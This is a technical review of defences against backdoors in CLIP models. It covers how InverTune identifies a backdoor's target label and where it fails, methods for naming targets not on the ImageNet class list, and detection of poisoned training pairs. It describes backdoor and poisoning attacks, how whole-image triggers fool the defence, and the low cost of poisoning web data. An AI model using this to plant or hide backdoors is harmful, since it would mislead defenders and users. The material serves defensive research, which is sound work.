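The theorem is also hard to reconcile with the second observation. If the UAP shifted every embedding by the same vector as the trigger, images with the UAP and images with the trigger would form one cluster. Sun and colleagues found two separate clusters, and repairing their models with UAPs instead of inverted triggers worked much less well.

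All of these tests are consistent with a weaker claim, that in a model with a strong backdoor, a suitable universal perturbation raises the target label more than any other. The identification rule requires only this empirical regularity. The rule came before the theory, since the June 2025 version of the paper by Sun and colleagues contains the rule, both observations and the BadCLIP result, but no theorem.

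### The list of labels is still there

InverTune optimises one perturbation instead of one per label. But its rule still chooses $y_t$ from a list, the 1,000 ImageNet class names.

The printed loss needs the list even earlier, because it takes the best wrong text from that list. If the attacker's target is not among the class texts, the loss does not directly reward moving images towards it. The loss still rewards moving images away from their correct text, which a backdoor does very effectively, and towards any listed text that happens to lie near the target. The search might therefore still find the backdoor, but this is less certain than when the target is listed.

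With a loss like AdvCLIP's, or the one Wang and colleagues use in their test, the defender does not need the list of labels until the counting step. Wang and colleagues' result for matching shapes is encouraging because their search used no text, and the target still came first out of 1,000 labels.

Sun and colleagues argue that the 1,000 ImageNet classes cover most real situations and that a target outside them would show up as a related class. All their targets were among these classes, so their experiments do not test this.

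### Which models and targets the evidence covers

The label counts come from one model per attack, each with a ResNet-50 image encoder and "mushroom" as the target. Sun and colleagues also tested InverTune on other models, but for most of those they published only how well the repair worked.

| Models | Targets | What is known about identification |
|---|---|---|
| Six attacks, ResNet-50 | mushroom | counts for the top two labels |
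| BadCLIP with two backdoors | mushroom and lemon | the two targets ranked first and second |
| BadCLIP, ResNet-50 | banana, lemon, ski | repair results only |
| BadCLIP on ResNet-101, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 | mushroom | repair results only |

The repairs in the last two rows brought the attack success rate down to 1.5% or less. The labels were therefore probably right, or at least close, because the repair fails when it starts from an unrelated label. But these results don't show whether the target led by 95 points or by half a point, and a defender with an unknown model would want to know how large a lead to expect.

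The model with two backdoors illustrates an advantage of ranking all the labels over SEER, which identifies only one target. A perturbation that activates two backdoors can move both target labels up the ranking. Sun and colleagues also built a model with four backdoors, but they do not report the ranking for it.

The backdoored models were only 53% to 59% accurate on ImageNet, and a weak model might be easier to push towards a single label. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the model until its accuracy exceeded 70% and repeated the test with BadNets, WaNet and BadCLIP. They also tested two versions of BadCLIP that the attacker had trained to resist InverTune. The rule returned the correct label in all five cases. However, the attacker designed the resistant versions to make trigger inversion harder and did not try to hide the target from the UAP in either one.

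Wang and colleagues provide the only published count for another encoder and target. They ran InverTune on a ViT-B/32 model with a BadCLIP backdoor aimed at "banana". With the perturbation, the model labelled 76.3% of the ImageNet validation images "banana". On the same type of encoder, InverTune identified the wrong label for two backdoors whose triggers covered the whole image.

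## When the procedure returns the wrong label

InverTune returns the label whose share of the predictions rises most under the perturbation. Some label always rises most, so the rule gives an answer even if the perturbation has missed the backdoor or the model has none. Both kinds of error occurred in tests of the method, and at least one wrong answer looked as convincing as a right one.

### The same target with two triggers

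Wang and colleagues tested whether the kind of trigger could cause such an error. They planted a BadCLIP backdoor aimed at "banana" in two models with ViT-B/32 image encoders. One model's trigger was BadCLIP's usual optimised patch, and the other's was an optimised change to the whole image. All other settings were the same. They then ran InverTune's identification step on both models, using a patch as the perturbation.

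| Trigger | Label returned | Share of images with that label |
|---|---|---|
| patch | banana | 76.3% |
| whole image | screen | 73.0% |

In the model with the whole-image trigger, "banana" hardly responded. A weak backdoor is an unlikely explanation, because the trigger worked on 93.8% of images. Sun and colleagues correctly identified the target for SIG and BadEncoder, whose triggers worked on only 83% and 80%.

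A defender would probably have believed the wrong answer, "screen". It made up 73% of the predictions, at least 46 points more than any other label and only 3 points less than the correct answer's share in the other model.

To measure the error's effect, Wang and colleagues ran the rest of InverTune twice on the model with the whole-image trigger, once with "screen" as the target and once with the true label, which they supplied themselves.

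| Label used for the repair | ASR afterwards | Clean accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| screen | 72.62% | 54.59% |
| banana | 3.45% | 54.59% |

The runs differed only in the label, which therefore accounts for the 69-point gap in attack success rate (ASR). Clean accuracy was the same in both, so a defender who checked only accuracy after the repair would not have noticed the mistake. Measuring ASR would have revealed it, but that requires the real trigger, which the defender does not have.

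The run with "banana" also suggests that InverTune's later steps can work on a whole-image trigger. The method failed at identification, but trigger inversion apparently worked well enough once it was given the right label.

This comparison covers two models, and Wang and colleagues do not report repeated runs, so it is unclear whether a second search would have returned "screen" again.

### A target in ninth place

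InverTune also failed on a BadVision backdoor whose target was "mushroom", again with a ViT-B/32 encoder. It returned "maraca", a kind of rattle. The table lists the five labels that rose most, according to Wang and colleagues, followed by the true target.

| Label | Share before | Share with the patch | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| maraca | 0.13% | 8.68% | 8.55 |
| drake | 0.00% | 6.49% | 6.49 |
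| kite | 0.04% | 2.74% | 2.70 |
| confectionery | 0.16% | 1.31% | 1.16 |
| jigsaw puzzle | 0.16% | 1.25% | 1.10 |
| mushroom | 0.30% | 1.01% | 0.72 |

"Mushroom" ranked ninth by increase and seventh by share, so a defender who checked the top five labels by either measure would have missed it.

The answer "maraca" looks much weaker than "screen". Fewer than one image in eleven got this label, and the label rose only 1.3 times as much as "drake". But a low share does not prove that an answer is wrong, since the correct label had a share of only 5.0% in Sun and colleagues' BadEncoder model.

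After the repair, BadVision's trigger still worked on 55.7% of images. Wang and colleagues did not repeat it with "mushroom" as the label, so the wrong label may not be the only reason the repair failed.

### Which triggers the patch misses

Wang and colleagues attribute both errors to a mismatch between InverTune's patch and a trigger that covers the whole image. Their test on 256 images supports this explanation, since the target ranked first only when the perturbation had the same kind of shape as the trigger. But the test cannot establish that shape is the cause, because BadVision and BadCLIP also differ in their training images and in how they fix the target. The banana test is better evidence, since its two models differed only in the trigger. A natural next step would be to try a whole-image perturbation on the model that returned "screen", but Wang and colleagues do not report doing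 so.

A trigger that covers the whole image does not always cause the error. Sun and colleagues identified the target for Blended, SIG and WaNet, although on a different image encoder. Wang and colleagues ran InverTune against Blended and SIG on ViT-B/32, the encoder on which it failed for BadVision. They do not report the labels it returned, but the repair reduced the ASR to 2.0% for Blended and 9.9% for SIG. In the two cases where the label is known to be wrong, the ASR after repair was still 55.7% and 72.6%. The labels for Blended and SIG were therefore probably right or close, and the choice of encoder probably does not cause the failures.

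Both known failures involve a whole-image trigger that the attacker optimised. Such a trigger may depend on many small changes acting together across the image, and a patch cannot reproduce those the way it might reproduce a simple pattern. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly.

### Weak backdoors

The procedure can also miss the target of a very weak backdoor. InverTune did not find the target in the model that Sun and colleagues poisoned at their lowest rate, 0.01%. The error did little harm, because the trigger worked on only 1.3% of images.

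At the next rate, where the trigger worked on 65.5% of images, InverTune's repair brought the ASR down to 0.05%, so it had probably identified the right label. Identification must start to work somewhere between these two strengths, but the tests do not show where. Even a trigger that works on a fifth of images could be useful to an attacker who can upload many images.

### Several backdoors

In the model with backdoors for "mushroom" and "lemon", the second backdoor showed up in trigger inversion as well as in the ranking of labels. When Sun and colleagues inverted a trigger for "mushroom" and applied it to clean images, the model labelled 85.6% of them "mushroom" and only 3.4% "lemon", but "lemon" was among the top three labels for 77.9%. A defender can therefore look for further targets among the labels ranked just below the top one.

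The model with four backdoors had the targets "mushroom", "lemon", "ski" and "swing". One round of repair reduced the ASR for "ski" to 0.7% but left the other three between 21% and 23%. That round probably used the label "ski", since repair of the model with two backdoors worked best for the label it used. A second round brought all four to 2.3% or less. A defender who stopped after one correct identification would have left three backdoors partly working.

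### Models without a backdoor

A clean model has no backdoor, so any label the procedure returns is wrong. Sun and colleagues tried to invert a trigger for each of the two labels that InverTune had returned for their clean CLIP model, "wool" and "desktop computer". The triggers worked on 0.06% and 0.17% of images, close to the 0.1% expected by chance with 1,000 labels. They completed the repair anyway, and clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 59.7% to 59.1% in one case and 59.0% in the other.

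The most common label can have a very high share even in a clean model. Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022), in *FG-UAP*, optimised a faint universal perturbation for each of nine ImageNet classifiers without backdoors. Their search uses no labels. It moves each image's features as far as possible from their original direction, much like the search in Wang and colleagues' 256-image test.

With the perturbation, the most common label made up 35% to 93% of predictions, whereas a typical label has a share of about 0.1%. All nine classifiers also assigned that label to the perturbation by itself. The perturbation seems to act like a picture of one class that overrides the photograph underneath. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) treats this concentration on one label as general among universal perturbations with no set target.

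The next table puts some of these results in order of the winning label's share.

| Model | Winning label | Share | Is it the target? | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP, patch trigger | mushroom | 97.2% | yes | Sun and colleagues |
| VGG19 classifier | brain coral | 93.5% | no backdoor | Ye and colleagues |
| BadCLIP, patch trigger | banana | 76.3% | yes | Wang and colleagues |
| BadCLIP, whole-image trigger | screen | 73.0% | no | Wang and colleagues |
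| ResNet-50 classifier | bubble | 51.2% | no backdoor | Ye and colleagues |
| WaNet | mushroom | 26.4% | yes | Sun and colleagues |
| BadVision | maraca | 8.7% | no | Wang and colleagues |
| BadEncoder | mushroom | 5.0% | yes | Sun and colleagues |

These studies used different perturbations, and Ye and colleagues' classifiers are not CLIP models, so the exact order means little. But correct answers appear at both the top and the bottom, with wrong ones in between, so no threshold on the share would separate them.

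A high share shows that the perturbation exploits a weakness that makes errors easy to cause. In a clean model, this weakness can only be natural. In a backdoored model, it may be the backdoor, but a perturbation of the wrong kind may exploit a natural weakness first, as probably happened with "screen".

### Attackers who prepare for the defence

InverTune identified the target in both BadCLIP models that Sun and colleagues trained to resist it. The inverted trigger worked on 95.8% of images in one model and 63.5% in the other, so the second attack made inversion harder. The repair still reduced the attack success rate to 0.13% and 0.01%.

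Neither attack tried to hide the target. The whole-image trigger in the banana test interfered with identification far more, although Wang and colleagues designed it for diagnosis rather than evasion.

Wang and colleagues came closer to testing concealment when they evaluated their defence, GARD, which uses both patches and whole-image perturbations. They trained BadCLIP and BadVision backdoors to react less to these perturbations, and GARD still brought the attack success rate below 1%. The perturbations therefore probably still affected the backdoors. However, Wang and colleagues do not report whether the target still ranked first, which a defender would need to know to identify it.

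### Checking an answer

The checks below are inferences from these results. None of the studies tried them as a set.

A defender should search with both a patch and a whole-image perturbation, since either one can miss a backdoor that the other finds. For BadVision, the two searches would probably return "maraca" and "mushroom". Such a disagreement shows that at least one label needs further testing, but not which label is right. A patch that is too large is probably safer than one that is too small. When Wang and colleagues varied the patch size in GARD, a patch as small as BadCLIP's trigger left an ASR of 6.6%, while larger ones left less than 1%.

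Repeating each search from a new random starting point can expose an unstable answer such as "wool". If ten labels were equally likely to win on a clean model, three runs would all agree by chance one time in a hundred. But natural weaknesses can also be stable. "Brain coral" was the most common label in three of Ye and colleagues' nine classifiers, which suggests some classes are easy to reach in many models. If the suspect model derives from OpenAI's CLIP, the defender can run the same searches on the public original. If the same label wins there, its win on the suspect model is weak evidence of a backdoor.

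The lead over the runner-up is worth recording, but a narrow lead can have several causes. "Mushroom" barely beat "agaric" in the WaNet model because the two words mean nearly the same thing. "Mushroom" and "lemon" ranked together because both were targets. "Maraca" and "drake" had similar rises, and neither was a target. A wide lead doesn't guarantee that the label is correct either. "Screen" was the wrong label even though its share was at least 2.7 times that of any other, while the correct label for BadNets rose only 1.7 times as much as its runner-up.

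Inverting a trigger for the suspected label is probably the most informative check. The table compares the rise of the identified label with the inverted trigger's success rate in Sun and colleagues' models.

| Model | Rise of the label in points | Success of the inverted trigger |
|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | 97.2 | 89.7% |
| Blended | 61.1 | 90.2% |
| BadNets | 39.9 | 83.7% |
| SIG | 37.4 | 76.4% |
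| WaNet | 26.4 | 90.8% |
| BadEncoder | 4.2 | 75.6% |
| Clean, "desktop computer" | not reported | 0.17% |
| Clean, "wool" | not reported | 0.06% |

Inversion separates the backdoored models from the clean one far better than the rise does. It is especially helpful for BadEncoder, where a rise of 4.2 points was inconclusive but the inverted trigger worked on three quarters of images.

The table has no row for a wrong label in a backdoored model, such as "screen" or "maraca", and Wang and colleagues do not report how well InverTune's inverted triggers worked for those two. A defender most needs to know how such triggers compare with one inverted for the true target. The closest evidence is CLIP-Inspector's result on everyday objects, where the trigger inverted for the true target worked far more often than those for the other classes.

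A successful inversion does not prove that a model has a backdoor, because a search with enough freedom can also succeed on a clean model. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) steered clean CLIP models towards ten chosen texts, using a single faint perturbation for all images. This worked on 57% of ImageNet images and on an average of 80% across eight datasets. They note that such a perturbation can serve as a backdoor trigger even if nobody has poisoned the model.

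Ye and colleagues did the same with one of their clean classifiers. They reached 73% to 84% for ten randomly chosen classes and 94% for "brain coral", the class that had already won when no target was set. A class that a clean model naturally favours can therefore pass both the identification step and an inversion test. Jindal and colleagues warn that limiting the size of the trigger does not fully prevent this.

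A label may still be the backdoor's target even if inversion fails to find a trigger for it. Sun and colleagues' search penalises the size of the trigger. When they made the penalty ten times stronger, the success rate fell from 76.4% to 0.05% for SIG, as low as on the clean model, and from 90.2% to 10.0% for Blended.

The defender should therefore invert triggers for the suspected label and for several unrelated labels under the same limits, and repeat this on a clean reference model. A planted target should stand out from the other labels in the suspect model but not in the reference model. Even then, the test identifies the target's subject more reliably than its exact wording, since a trigger for "agaric" would probably also work in a model whose target was "mushroom".

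All this takes more computation than a single run of InverTune, but not a prohibitive amount. Based on Wang and colleagues' timings, three searches with each kind of perturbation would take about eight hours on one graphics card, if a whole-image search takes as long as a patch search. Inverting triggers for ten labels would add about two hours per model.

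## Naming a target that is not on the word list

InverTune chooses the target from the 1,000 ImageNet class names. If the attacker's text is not among them, a perturbation that activates the backdoor still moves images towards the target, but the defender has to find text that describes where they end up. Better candidate text does not help if the perturbation fails to activate the backdoor, as happened when Wang and colleagues used the wrong kind of perturbation.

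### How the list affects the answer

The simplest approach is to score a longer list. For each text $t$, the defender can measure how much closer the perturbation brings the images to it:

$$r(t)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\big[s(x',t)-s(x,t)\big]$$

Here $x'$ is the image $x$ with the perturbation. Synonyms distort this average less than they distort a count of labels, because two texts can both score high on the same image.

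The subtraction matters because CLIP's image and text embeddings form two separate cones, as Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*. The cosine similarity between two images or two captions is usually clearly positive, while between an image and a caption it tends to be closer to zero. Some texts lie closer than others to the image cone as a whole, so they score well with almost any image.

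Suppose the word "photo" has a cosine of 0.21 with ordinary images and 0.22 with perturbed ones, while "mushroom" goes from 0.10 to 0.20. "Photo" has the higher final cosine, but "mushroom" has risen ten times as much. Bhalla and colleagues remove the offset more directly by subtracting the average image embedding from each image embedding and the average text embedding from each text embedding, then rescaling the results to unit length. A defender who does this should compute both averages with the suspect model.

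A longer list covers more subjects, but it can still leave out a whole field. CLIP Interrogator, a tool that writes prompts for image generators, uses a bank of about 106,000 artist names and phrases. In *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, Wen, Goldblum and colleagues (2023) compared it with their own method, which needs no bank. They generated new images from each method's prompts and measured how similar these were to the originals. CLIP Interrogator did better on three of four image collections. On the fourth, celebrity portraits, it scored 0.558 and their method scored 0.602. Wen and colleagues note that the bank has few words for real human faces.

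A long list also contains words that describe the perturbation. A patch of coloured noise may move images towards "mosaic" or "glitch art" more than towards the target. Running the same patched images through the public CLIP model should identify such words, because the patch would move images towards them there too.

The wording of each entry also affects its score. The template "a photo of a ..." suits class names such as "mushroom" but not slogans such as "sold out". If the defender scores some candidates as bare words and others as full captions, part of the difference between their scores comes from their form. It is safer to put every candidate through the same set of templates, including one that leaves it unchanged, and average its scores.

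### Whether a relative on the list is enough

Sun and colleagues defend the ImageNet list because its classes come from WordNet, so a target missing from the list should have a closely related word on it. In their example, "agaric" rose along with "mushroom" and worked almost as well when used as the label for the repair.

But "mushroom" was on the list, as were all their other targets. A direct test would be to delete "mushroom" from the list and rerun the identification, but they do not report doing this.

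Their published counts suggest what would happen if "mushroom" were not on the defender's list. In the BadCLIP model, "agaric" was the only other label that rose noticeably, so it would probably rank first. In the BadNets model, "echidna" had already gained 11,641 images, so the defender would get "echidna" as the answer unless one other label collected enough of the 19,981 "mushroom" images to overtake it. The runners-up for Blended and BadEncoder were "doormat" and "pillow", which are also unrelated to mushrooms, but their leads over other labels were small enough for a fungus label to overtake them easily.

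Mushrooms are also a favourable case because ImageNet has seven other classes of fungi, including "bolete" and "stinkhorn". Few subjects have so many closely related words on the list.

The labels "mushroom" and "agaric" respond together because CLIP gives their names similar embeddings. WordNet probably has little to do with the result. The ImageNet class "mushroom" is the food, which WordNet lists under vegetables, near "artichoke" and "cardoon", while "agaric" is in a different branch, with the fungi. InverTune's rule doesn't use the WordNet hierarchy, and a defender could not look up the target's relatives there without already knowing the target.

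The argument is weakest for targets that are not kinds of things. ImageNet's classes are animals, plants, objects and some scenes. A shoe brand might show up as "running shoe", which would identify the product but not the brand. A politician's name might show up as "suit" or "microphone". An attacker who wants a content filter to pass forbidden pictures might choose "suitable for all ages", and no ImageNet class is obviously related to that phrase. SEER, whose joint search ranks all of CLIP's tokens, returned "enthusiastic" for a model whose target was that word, which a search limited to ImageNet's classes could not have done.

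### Captions that match and paraphrases that do not

Using a near relative works only if the backdoor also affects the texts around its target. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP*, found that this effect can be weak. An ordinary photograph of a mushroom lies close to the caption that CLIP predicts for it and to paraphrases of that caption, which they call deep matching. A triggered image lies close to the target caption but far from its paraphrases, which they call shallow matching.

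They use the difference to decide whether a single image carries a trigger. Their method, Subspace Detection, works as follows, according to a summary of the paper on the website Papernotes:

1. Take the caption that the model predicts for the image, and compute its embedding $z_t$.
2. Write variants of the caption by paraphrasing it, translating it and changing its font, and compute their embeddings.
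3. Fit a low-dimensional flat surface through all these points with principal component analysis, a standard way to find the directions in which points vary most.
4. On this surface, sample points that lie further from $z_t$ than the variants do, in the same directions. Keep those whose cosine with $z_t$ is still close to that of the variants.
5. Fit a Gaussian distribution to the points that remain, and repeat the sampling and fitting to get a mixture of three Gaussians.
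6. Draw $n$ points $z_1,\dots,z_n$ from the mixture and compute their average distance from the image embedding $z_v$:

$$D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert z_v-z_i\rVert_2$$

The detector flags the image if $D$ is above a threshold, which the defender sets using a few clean images. The fourth step matters because real mushroom photographs stay fairly close to the sampled points, while triggered images get farther from them as the points move away from the exact caption.

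Song and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-50 versions of CLIP with seven attacks, including BadNets, Blended, SIG, WaNet and BadCLIP. The table gives the average AUROC for separating triggered from clean images. ImageNet-R contains artworks and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings. STRIP is an older detector designed for ordinary classifiers.

| | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
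|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace Detection | 0.922 | 0.858 | 0.873 |
| One paraphrase only | 0.686 | 0.651 | 0.649 |
| STRIP | 0.456 | 0.480 | 0.466 |

The weak result for a single paraphrase shows that one rewording is not a reliable test. The direction of sampling also matters. When Song and colleagues reversed it, the AUROC for WaNet fell from 0.931 to 0.246. A value that far below 0.5 means that triggered images usually looked less suspicious than clean ones. This fits their observation that triggered images are sometimes closer to the exact target caption than clean images are to their own captions.

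Shallow matching is compatible with the results for "agaric", which rose almost as much as "mushroom" in Sun and colleagues' WaNet model, because the two studies measure different things. Suppose a triggered photograph of a dog has a cosine of 0.24 with the target caption, 0.16 with a paraphrase and 0.12 with "dog". A real mushroom photograph might have a cosine of 0.23 with the same paraphrase. The triggered photograph is a poor match by comparison, so Subspace Detection could flag it. The paraphrase still beats "dog", so it would come first on a list that lacked the target caption. If the paraphrase's cosine were 0.11 instead, the model would label the photograph "dog" and the backdoor would not show up in the label counts.

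An approximate word list therefore works only if inexact wording lowers the target's score by less than its lead over the other labels. The size of that drop probably depends on how the attacker trained the backdoor. Training on 131 different captions about mushrooms ties the trigger to many phrasings, with the class name among them. If the attacker used one fixed slogan instead, the trigger is tied to that single phrasing, and a list of related words may miss it.

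*Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting* (2024), which studies a similar detector, seems to suggest the opposite. It reports that triggered images are insensitive to changes in the text that describes a class. Perhaps a triggered image matches any text that contains the target's name, but not text that replaces the name with a paraphrase. If so, a defender should try different names for the same thing before trying different descriptions.

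Shallow matching could also help identify the target. If one caption scores well above all its paraphrases, it may be the attacker's exact text. This test needs images with a perturbation that the defender optimised without any text, because images with a trigger inverted for "mushroom" would match that exact word best just because the defender optimised for it. The pattern may not appear in text-free perturbation images, though. Song and colleagues studied images with the real trigger, and Sun and colleagues found that images with a universal perturbation form a different cluster.

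### Producing text without a complete list

Several methods turn an image embedding into text without scoring every possible phrase. They come from research on describing and generating images. Their papers test them on ordinary images with clean CLIP models, and none measures whether the method can name a backdoor's target. To try one on a suspect model, a defender would use images that carry the perturbation instead of ordinary ones.

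Wen and colleagues optimise the tokens themselves, with a method called PEZ. To make gradient descent work despite the gaps between tokens, PEZ keeps two versions of the text, a row of freely adjustable vectors and a row of real tokens:

1. Start with the vectors of a few randomly chosen tokens, for instance eight.
2. Round each vector to the nearest real token, and compute the embedding of the resulting text.
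3. Measure the loss, which is 1 minus the cosine between this text and the image, and compute how each rounded vector should change to lower it.
4. Apply these changes to the adjustable vectors, then return to step 2.

Small changes to the adjustable vectors add up until one of them rounds to a different token. The rounded text after 3,000 iterations is the answer. For a picture of a campfire under the night sky, the answer included "milkyway" and "campfire", along with strings that are not words.

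The loss rewards any string with the right embedding, readable or not. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Visually Guided Decoding*, offer an explanation for the gibberish. A search for the text $T$ that makes an image $I$ most probable is, by Bayes' rule, a search for

$$\hat T=\arg\max_T \frac{P(T\mid I)}{P(T)}$$

Dividing by $P(T)$ favours texts that are improbable in ordinary language, and more tokens give the search more room to exploit this. When Kim and colleagues ran PEZ on web images, the images generated from its 16-token prompts had a similarity of 0.538 to the originals, compared with 0.507 for 64-token prompts.

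Their own method uses a language model to propose words and CLIP to choose among them. It looks for the text that maximises

$$P_{\text{CLIP}}(I\mid T)\,P_{\text{LLM}}(T)^{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much fluency counts. The search begins with the token in CLIP's vocabulary that best matches the image. It keeps ten partial texts at a time, extends each with the ten next tokens that the language model finds most probable, and retains the best ten of the resulting hundred. A caption of ten tokens takes roughly 1,000 passes through CLIP's text encoder, which is very little compared with the number of possible ten-token strings. For a backdoor, the first token could come from SEER.

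On everyday photographs, this method's 32-token texts were closer in meaning to human captions than PEZ's (0.842 against 0.780), but the images generated from them were slightly less similar to the originals (0.670 against 0.685). Making the text readable therefore reduces accuracy slightly. The reduction could be larger for backdoors, because the language model steers the search towards things people commonly write, while an attacker can choose an unusual string as the target. A smaller $\alpha$ would reduce this problem but bring back some gibberish.

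SpLiCE, the method that Bhalla and colleagues propose, describes an image as a weighted sum of a few concepts. Its vocabulary holds the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from a large set of web captions, after the removal of near-duplicates. With their centred text embeddings as the columns of a matrix $C$, and the centred image embedding $z$, it solves

$$\min_{w\ge 0}\ \lVert Cw-z\rVert_2^2+2\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

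The second term drives most of the weights in $w$ to zero, so that only 5 to 20 concepts remain.

SpLiCE still has a fixed word list, but it can describe things that are not on it. For example, Bhalla and colleagues report that it describes the curly-coated retriever, a black dog with tight curls, as a combination of "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". This works because CLIP's embeddings are roughly additive. When Bhalla and colleagues joined two captions, the embedding of the joined text had an average cosine of 0.88 with a weighted sum of the two captions' embeddings.

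Combinations of listed words have limits too. Many ImageNet classes are species such as the red-breasted merganser, and adding the class names to the vocabulary clearly improved accuracy. A brand or a person's name would probably also be hard to describe by combining other words. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) contrasts SpLiCE with DN-CBM, which learns its dictionary rather than using a word list, but someone still has to name the learned entries.

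SpLiCE's sums preserve most of what CLIP needs to classify an image, but they reproduce the embedding little better than sums of random vectors do. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the rest of the embedding has no meaning that words could express. Backdoors call for further caution because triggered images lie apart from ordinary ones, so words may miss an even larger part of their embeddings. *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* (2025) decomposes the embeddings of triggered images into contributions from parts of the picture and the network, which helps to locate the backdoor in the model but does not name its target.

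The last method writes a whole caption. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *DeCap*, train a small language model to reconstruct a sentence from its CLIP text embedding. Training needs only text, so a defender could repeat it with the suspect model's own text encoder. But the decoder has learned to read text embeddings, and an image embedding lies in the other cone. Li and colleagues therefore first replace the image embedding $v$ with a weighted average of stored caption embeddings $m_1,\dots,m_N$:

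$$v_{\text{proj}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i m_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\exp(m_i\cdot v/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(m_k\cdot v/\tau)}$$

Decoding the image embedding directly, without this step, scored 8.1 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions. Decoding the single nearest stored caption scored 27.1, and decoding the weighted average scored 42.1.

The stored captions still limit which targets can be named, but a small number of captions near the target can be enough. With $\tau=0.01$, a caption whose cosine is 0.24 gets about 163,000 times the weight of one at 0.12. If 40 captions about mushrooms matched a triggered image at 0.24 and the rest of a million captions matched it at 0.12, those 40 would supply 87% of the average. If the store had no caption near the target, the weight would go to the closest captions it did have, and the decoder would write a fluent sentence about the wrong subject.

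### From a broad list to a caption

These methods can be combined so that each stage narrows the search for the next. In this invented example, the attacker's target is the caption "northern lights over a frozen lake", which has no counterpart in ImageNet. The defender, who has a perturbation that activates the backdoor, computes the rise $r(t)$ for texts from three sources.

| Source | Text | Rise in cosine |
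|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes | alp | 0.04 |
| ImageNet classes | lakeside | 0.04 |
| ImageNet classes | geyser | 0.03 |
| Common words and phrases | northern lights | 0.10 |
| Common words and phrases | aurora | 0.08 |
| Common words and phrases | night sky | 0.06 |
| Captions | northern lights over a frozen lake | 0.15 |
| Captions | northern lights over a lake | 0.11 |
| Captions | aurora borealis above an icy lake | 0.09 |
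| Captions | northern lights over a desert | 0.08 |

On the ImageNet list, "alp" ties with "lakeside", so a rule that must return one label would pick one of them almost at random. Three landscape labels have small, similar rises, which suggests that the target is some kind of scenery that is not on the list.

The defender then scores a list of common words and phrases, such as SpLiCE's vocabulary. "Northern lights" now ranks first, rising more than twice as much as any ImageNet class. The defender can ask a language model to write captions using the top-ranked words, or start Kim and colleagues' search from those words.

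The defender changes one part of the caption at a time. Replacing the lake with a desert lowers the score, so the lake is probably part of the target. Adding "frozen" raises the score. A paraphrase that uses "aurora borealis" and "icy" means the same as the best caption but scores much lower, as expected if the matching is shallow.

Word order is harder to establish. Bhalla and colleagues cite research in which models like CLIP treat a text much like an unordered bag of words. "A frozen lake under the northern lights" might score almost as high as the true caption, so the defender would have no good reason to prefer one over the other.

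The highest-scoring caption could reflect a quirk of this one perturbation rather than the backdoor's target, so the defender should score the same captions again with a second perturbation and on the public CLIP model.

If the attacker had used a hundred different captions about the northern lights, many of the defender's captions would probably score about equally well. The search should then stop at "northern lights", because extra words would add detail the target does not have.

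## Finding the target from suspicious images or training data

A defender who has only the model must reconstruct the target from how the model responds to perturbations, but some defenders have more evidence. A company that trained the model has the training data, and if an attacker poisoned that data, the captions contain the target text. A company that runs the model as a service sees the images users upload, some of which may contain the real trigger. In both cases, the defender must first find the few suspicious items among many ordinary ones.

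### Poisoned pairs in the training data

In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) look for poisoned pairs by measuring how isolated their images are. Triggered images form a tight cluster, so a poisoned image has close neighbours in the full dataset. But it usually has none in a small random sample, because the sample is unlikely to include another poisoned image. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a sample of 1,024 pairs that contains one poisoned image has a 90% chance of containing no other. The poisoned image's nearest neighbours are then clean images, which lie far away, whereas a clean photograph of a dog will probably have photographs of other animals nearby.

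The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a CLIP model on the untrusted data in the usual way.
2. Draw a random batch of 2,048 pairs and compute their image and text embeddings.
3. For each image $q$, find its $k=16$ nearest neighbours in the batch, and record the distance to the sixteenth, $d_k(q)$.
4. Compare this distance with the same distance for each neighbour $o$.

The simplest comparison, known as SLOF, is the average ratio:

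$$\text{SLOF}(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

If the distance is 1.2 for the image and 0.8 for each of its neighbours, the score is 1.5. A second version, DAO, raises each ratio to the power of the estimated number of dimensions the data fill around that neighbour. With ten dimensions, the ratio of 1.5 becomes about 58.

Huang and colleagues trained models from scratch on the 2.3 million CC3M pairs that were still online. The table gives the AUROC for separating poisoned from clean pairs. In the clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to images whose true captions mention the target.

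| Attack | DAO, ResNet-50 | DAO, ViT-B/16 | Distance $d_k$ alone, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.999 | 0.953 | 0.985 |
| Blended | 0.999 | 0.845 | 0.997 |
| WaNet | 0.999 | 0.956 | 0.985 |
| SIG | 0.997 | 0.961 | 0.993 |
| Clean-label patch | 0.971 | 0.708 | 0.692 |

The defender controls the training and can use a ResNet-50 just for detection, so the weaker results for ViT-B/16 matter less. Training the model takes about 100 hours on one graphics card, and scoring the dataset then takes 15 minutes on four.

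Sampling does not fully explain why the detector works. At a poisoning rate of 5%, a batch contains about 100 poisoned images, so all 16 nearest neighbours of a poisoned image could be poisoned too, but DAO's AUROC for the patch was still 0.997. It fell to 0.65 at a rate of 10% and recovered to almost 1 when Huang and colleagues compared each image with 256 neighbours instead of 16. Poisoning rates this high are unlikely in web data. Huang and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of a web-scale dataset for $10 by buying expired domains, while 0.1% would cost about $10,000.

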